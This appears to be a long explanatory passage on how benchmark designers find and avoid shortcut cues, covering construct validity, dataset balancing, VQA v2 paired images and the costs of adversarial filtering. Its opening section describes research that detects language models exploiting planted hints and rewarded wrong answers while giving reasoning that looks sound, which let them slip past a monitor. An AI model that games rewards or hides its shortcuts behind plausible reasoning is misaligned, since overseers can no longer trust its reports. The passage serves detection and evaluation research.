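They interrupt the model after each step of its reasoning and insert a marker that makes it start its final answer. They then read the probabilities it gives to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and calculate

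C = Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. C is zero when the model is certain and becomes more negative as the probabilities spread out. If one token has a probability of 97% and another has 3%, C is −0.13. If ten digits are equally likely, it is −2.30. The area under the curve of C over the whole reasoning gives one score per response, and a high score means that the model committed early. The calculation doesn't require the correct answer.

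To test the method, researchers planted shortcuts in mathematics and programming problems in three ways. Some prompts included a claim that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain value. Others hid the answer, such as in the question's index number, and the model learned to use it during training. In the third, the training program rewarded certain wrong answers, such as any number divisible by five. For the two kinds of hint, a response counted as a shortcut if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it.

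On three small open models, the new method distinguished shortcut responses from genuine ones with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.95 in mathematics and 0.64 to 0.77 in programming. Programming answers are longer, so the first token is less informative. When GPT-4o checked the written reasoning for shortcuts, its F1 in mathematics was 0.59 to 0.66, compared with 0.73 to 0.95 for the new method. The explanations evidently looked sound even when the model had copied the answer.

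The method's value for ordinary benchmarks is still uncertain. Zhang and colleagues tested it only on shortcuts they had planted, using difficult problems and models of three to four billion parameters. They also used labelled examples to choose the score above which a response counts as a shortcut. A stronger model might commit to an answer early because it can solve the problem at once, and the score alone can't distinguish that from a shortcut, though removing the suspected cue can.

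### An order of checks for a finished draft

Suppose a designer has drafted 2,000 items, each with a photograph of a street and a statement about it. Half of the statements are true. The results that follow are invented to show how the checks build on each other, starting with the one that takes the least work.

1. **Count words (minutes).** The statements contain 1,500 different words. Testing each word against both labels makes 3,000 tests, so the corrected cutoff is z = 4.5. "No" appears in 100 statements, 80 of them false, which gives z = 0.3/0.05 = 6. A program that answers "false" when it finds "no" and "true" otherwise gets 80 + 980 = 1,060 items right, or 53%. The cue is real but worth only three points.

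2. **Train a model on the text alone (under an hour).** Brown and colleagues' version of this test took 36 minutes for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions on one graphics processor. The designer keeps all statements about the same photograph together. The model scores 52% before training and 64% after it, so the statements contain many more cues than "no".

3. **Train a weak model on complete items (about an hour).** A simple classifier that uses word counts and the average colour of the photograph scores 65%, and a strong model scores 88%. The weak model does barely better than the text alone, so there is no sign of a simple colour cue.

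4. **Randomise the suspected cue (a few hours).** The designer writes 100 true and 100 false statements that contain "no". The strong model gets 92 of the false ones right but only 64 of the true ones, for an accuracy of 78%. With the draft's mix of 80% false statements, the same results would give 86.4%. The model therefore uses the cue, with a shortcut gap of 8.4 points on these statements. Since only 5% of the draft contains "no", the cue adds about 0.4 points to the model's total score.

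5. **Edit 200 items so that the answer changes (about seven hours).** The strong model gets 88% of the originals right and 70% of the edited versions, while people score 95% and 94%. The model must be relying on something besides "no", and the designer sorts its errors by type of edit to find candidates.

6. **Inspect attribution maps (a day or more).** The maps often highlight a date stamp in the corner of the photographs. The designer covers the stamp in 300 of them, and accuracy falls only from 88% to 87%. The stamp is conspicuous, but the model hardly uses it.

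## How benchmark designers avoid shortcuts

Keeping a cue out of a benchmark is easier than removing it later, and the first step is to state what a score should prove. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines construct validity, the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for a claim about an ability. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers can't observe traits such as personality directly.

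Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced a suitable language-model benchmark. Of these, 78.2% defined the ability they tested, though nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured that ability, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These figures depend a good deal on the reviewers' judgement. On the 46 papers that two reviewers coded, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

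The review ends with eight recommendations:

- define the ability
- measure nothing else
- choose representative items
- report the limits of reused data
- prepare for models that have seen the test
- use statistics
- analyse errors
- justify the benchmark's validity

Exams reused as benchmarks can have unrepresentative questions. For example, AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators, uses numbers that suit hand calculation, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

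A designer can also write down in advance which results would count against the claim that a benchmark tests the intended reasoning. Bowman and Dahl (2021) propose in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that no system should score near human level unless it does what the task requires. For a theory-of-mind test, the designer could specify that any rule that ignores the nesting of beliefs must score close to chance. Hi-ToM would have failed that check, since one such rule answers 95% of its questions correctly.

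Designers can also compare a benchmark with other tests. Its scores should correlate with scores on tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and not with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both ideas to 56 benchmarks. But agreement between two tests is weak evidence of validity if they share a cue. SNLI and MNLI would probably agree well partly because crowd workers wrote both in the same way.

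### Collecting the items

Every source should supply every class in the same proportions. In the earlier example of two hospitals with disease rates of 60% and 40%, a network could score 60% just by recognising the hospital. If each hospital supplied 1,000 X-rays, the designer could lower that score to 50% by keeping 400 diseased and 400 healthy images from each and discarding the other 400 in total.

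*When More is Less* (2023) tested balancing disease rates across hospitals. Adding data from a second hospital could make a model worse for the group of patients it served worst, and balancing often helped, but not always. Part of the problem was that balancing discards data, since it helped more consistently when the compared datasets were the same size. Equal rates also leave other cues in place, because each hospital might still use a portable machine for its sickest patients.

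When people write the items, their habits are the main source of cues. Gardner and colleagues model a habit as a tendency to discard. A writer thinks of an item, notices that a certain word appears with an unexpected label, and with probability r drops the item and thinks of another. With two equally common labels, the share of the word's occurrences that have the favoured label is then

p = 1/(2 − r)

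If r is 0.2, p is 55.6%. Collecting more items from the same writers doesn't bring p closer to 50%, but it makes the bias easier to detect. In the single-feature test, z would be about 0.11√n, which passes a cutoff of 5 once the word has occurred about 2,000 times.

Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ, because their biases partly cancel out. It doesn't help with habits that come from the instructions, such as the use of "outdoors" in SNLI. Gardner and colleagues suggest prompting writers with images instead of text, or giving them random words to include. The designers of OCNLI, a Chinese inference dataset, paid bonuses for items that avoided overused words, and Bowman and Dahl report that small interventions like this clearly improved the data. Such a bonus should apply to every label, because a word that writers avoid under only one label becomes a clue to the others, as "no"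 would have if only the contradictions containing it had been deleted from SNLI.

ANLI's designers rewarded writers for fooling a model. According to *Adversarial NLI* (2019), other people then have to check the items, because a writer can also fool the model by giving an item the wrong label.

Designers who edit existing items can follow a rule derived by Gardner and colleagues that the edits should change the label about half the time. Suppose 80% of the original items containing a certain word are labeled "positive". If the edits change the label in half of those items, the positive share becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 50%, so the word no longer predicts the label. The calculation assumes that label changes are unrelated to which words the editor touches, which Gardner and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic for human editors. Still, the rule fits their two examples. In the contrast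 set for BoolQ, where editing removed most single-word cues, the label changed 43% of the time for the median word. In the contrast set for IMDb, where the cues remained, the label always changed.

### Two images for every question

Visual question answering shows what balancing a dataset can achieve. In the original VQA dataset, people wrote questions about photographs while looking at them, so they tended to ask about things the photographs showed. "Yes" was the right answer to 87% of the questions that began "Do you see a", and "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of those that began "What sport is".

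In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) balanced the answers to individual questions to make it harder for a model to guess the answer without using the image. Their dataset, VQA v2, pairs most questions with two similar photographs for which the correct answers differ. Making "yes" and "no" equally common across the whole dataset would not have been enough, because a model could still learn that questions starting "Is there a clock" almost always have the answer "yes".

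An earlier project, *Yin and Yang* (2015), had people rearrange clipart scenes until the answer to a yes-or-no question about each scene flipped. Photographs are much harder to rearrange, so Goyal and colleagues instead showed a worker the question, its answer and the 24 photographs most similar to the original. The worker picked one for which the question made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph, and their most common answer became the label.

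The table shows the scores a model can get on an invented pair of photographs without seeing them. The question for both is "Is the dog asleep?", and the answer is "yes" for the first photograph and "no" for the second.

| Strategy without the photographs | First photograph | Second photograph | Items right | Chance of getting both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | Right | Wrong | 1 of 2 | 0% |
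| Always "no" | Wrong | Right | 1 of 2 | 0% |
| Toss a coin each time | Right half the time | Right half the time | 1 of 2 on average | 25% |

When the question "Is the dog sleeping?" is paired with two clipart scenes, one where the answer is yes and one where it is no, a model that ignores the scenes gets one of the two right on average, even if it has learned that people usually ask this about sleeping dogs. Giving credit only when both answers are right is stricter. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) used this measure on the clipart scenes and describes it as the only one on which models that guess from the question score zero. That is true of a model that always gives the same answer to the same question, but a model that guesses at random would get both right about a quarter of the time.

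The real dataset is not fully balanced. For 22% of the original questions, workers found no suitable photograph, often because it would have had to show something rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. In about 9% of the pairs, the two photographs had the same answer. A model that sees only the question could therefore, in principle, still get about 60% of the items right: all the unpaired ones, both in each pair that shares an answer, and one in each remaining pair.

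Goyal and colleagues compared a question-only network with the winner of the 2016 VQA competition.

| Training data | Test data | Question only | Competition winner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 48.2 | 60.4 | 12.2 |
| Original | Balanced | 41.4 | 54.2 | 12.8 |
| Balanced, cut to the original size | Balanced | 41.5 | 56.1 | 14.6 |
| Balanced, full | Balanced | 43.0 | 59.1 | 16.1 |

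They conclude from the drop between the first two rows that existing models had exploited patterns in the questions. Some of the drop may instead come from the harder visual task of telling two similar photographs apart. The last column is better evidence that balancing worked, because training on balanced data increased the benefit of seeing the photographs, even with no more data than before.

Another model in the comparison scored much lower when graded by pairs. After training on the balanced data, it scored 54.6 on single items but got both answers right for only 17.7% of the pairs. It gave the same answer to both photographs in 49.4% of the pairs.

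### Building the test set and reporting the score

Careful data collection won't remove every cue, so the test set should include items in which each suspected cue no longer predicts the label. If coloured patches usually appear beside benign skin lesions, for example, the test set should include photographs of cancers with patches. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives the example that a film review's verdict shouldn't depend on who the actors are. A designer could test this by swapping the actors' names.

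Items where the shortcut fails need a separate score, or a large number of ordinary items will hide the model's failures on them. There also have to be enough of these items to measure accuracy precisely. At 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way with 200 items and about 3 with 1,000. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand items can reliably detect a rise from 80% to 81%, but that for stronger models, a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many.

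Benchmark designers should report baseline scores alongside the headline score. On one of VQA v2's official test sets, the competition winner scored 62.3, which looks less impressive next to the 44.3 of a question-only model and the 26.0 of always answering "yes". Always answering "yes" still scored 61.2 on the yes-or-no questions alone, so the dataset's balancing was incomplete for those questions.

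Designers can't rely on other researchers to report their less flattering scores. SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, required users to run a gender bias test before they could see their other results, but Bowman and Dahl found that most papers left that score out. A public ranking would avoid this if it showed the baselines and the score on broken items next to each model's total.

Designers also need to retest the data after every repair, because deleting items changes which remaining items are predictable. Namjoo and colleagues compared two ways of deleting pairs from TruthfulQA. When they scored all the pairs once and deleted them in that order, the AUC of their six-feature classifier never fell below 0.583. When they rescored the pairs after each deletion, the AUC fell to 0.51 with 401 of the 790 pairs left.

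When designers retest a repaired benchmark, they should include a method that didn't guide the repair, since a trained classifier found cues in GoldenSwag that prompting had missed. Designers also have alternatives to deleting a flagged question. Brown and colleagues let them decide whether to rewrite the question, vary the answers more or accept the bias.

### Whether a dataset can be free of cues

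Gardner and colleagues' formula implies that almost every common word in a large, human-written dataset will correlate slightly with some label. They want designers to reduce all such correlations.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing single words would not be enough. They illustrate this with a training set of four short reviews.

| Text | Label |
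|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Benchmark designers can balance a sentiment dataset so that no single word predicts the label. Suppose a dataset labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word appears once with each label, but a model can still memorise the four phrases without learning what "not" means. It would then call "not very good" positive because the text contains "very good".

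The designer could also balance pairs of words, then groups of three, and so on. But once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, each text is equally likely to have any label, and there is nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate amount of balancing would remove the cues while preserving what the model is meant to learn.

Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that designers should want a fully balanced dataset. People rely on default assumptions when a text leaves things out, for instance that someone who gets a gift is happy or that an elephant is taller than a zebra. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a model without them would understand language worse. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they want models to unlearn.

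Eisenstein replies to Gardner and colleagues that some correlations between words and labels are harmful and others are not. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a good review in sentences such as "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. The correlation with "pizza" is the harmful one, because it will fail wherever reviewers dislike pizza. The two correlations can't be distinguished by word counts alone, so someone who understands the task has to decide which to remove.

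*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from features that are necessary but not sufficient for determining it, such as negation. A model should ignore the first kind but needs the second, so training it to disregard "not" would make it worse at reading.

Much of the disagreement over balancing comes from treating training data and test data alike. The worry that balancing removes common sense applies mainly to training data, since a balanced test set doesn't erase what a model has already learned, but it does penalise the model for relying on a sensible default. VQA v2 would be a poor test of whether a model has learned that bananas are usually yellow, but that is acceptable in a test of whether it uses the image. How much to balance therefore depends on which ability the designer wants to measure.

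Schwartz and Stanovsky propose three alternatives, including adding more texts with negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor so that models learn when a word's usual meaning doesn't apply.

Benchmark designers can also let models decline to answer or ask for more information. The sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" could be praise or complaint, but RoBERTa labelled it "positive" with 99.99% confidence, probably because of "great" and "surprise". However, models can also learn shortcuts for when to abstain. Fact-verification models, for example, learned to recognise the placeholder that marked missing evidence instead of judging whether the evidence was sufficient.

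One proposal is to stop fine-tuning on large datasets, give models a few examples at most, and put the effort into larger test sets. Much of the field has since moved in this direction. This approach prevents models from learning a benchmark's cues from its training set, but it doesn't remove cues from the test set. Models that were prompted without fine-tuning still chose many correct answers in ARC and HellaSwag when they saw only the answer options.

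### What filtering costs

Filtering out the items that a model finds easy may remove cues nobody has identified, with little effort. But it leaves fewer items, which widens the margin of error, and it can change what the test covers, as it did with VSI-Bench. It can also remove every item that tests a skill the filtering model has already mastered, so a later model that lacks the skill would not score lower for it.

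Filtering also favours models that differ from the one used as the filter. Suppose two models each get 80% of 1,000 items right, and their errors are unrelated. If the designer keeps only the 200 items that the first model got wrong, the first scores 0% and the second about 80%, although they were equally accurate on the full set. Bowman and Dahl warn that this rewards researchers for building models that are different without being better.

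*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* measured these effects by running AFLite on the evaluation items of four datasets, using each of 18 language models in turn as the filter. The first round alone usually removed more than half of the items. A model usually fell several places in the ranking when it was tested on items it had filtered, and no model ever rose. Similarly, on ANLI, RoBERTa scored well below chance on the later rounds, in which writers had tried to fool it.

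Stronger filters also made the rankings less stable. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and random guessing would score about 33%. With the scores so close together, a few items could change a model's rank.

The five crowd workers who had labelled each item in SNLI and MNLI also agreed less on the items that survived filtering, and the stronger the filter, the less they agreed. Some of these items may be difficult, but others may be ambiguous or mislabelled, and a benchmark made up largely of them would partly measure how well a model predicts disputed labels. Filtering with several models might treat the models more equally, but it would not solve this problem, which appeared with every filter. The paper recommends testing a wide range of models on a filtered set and not using the filtering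 model to judge how hard the set is.
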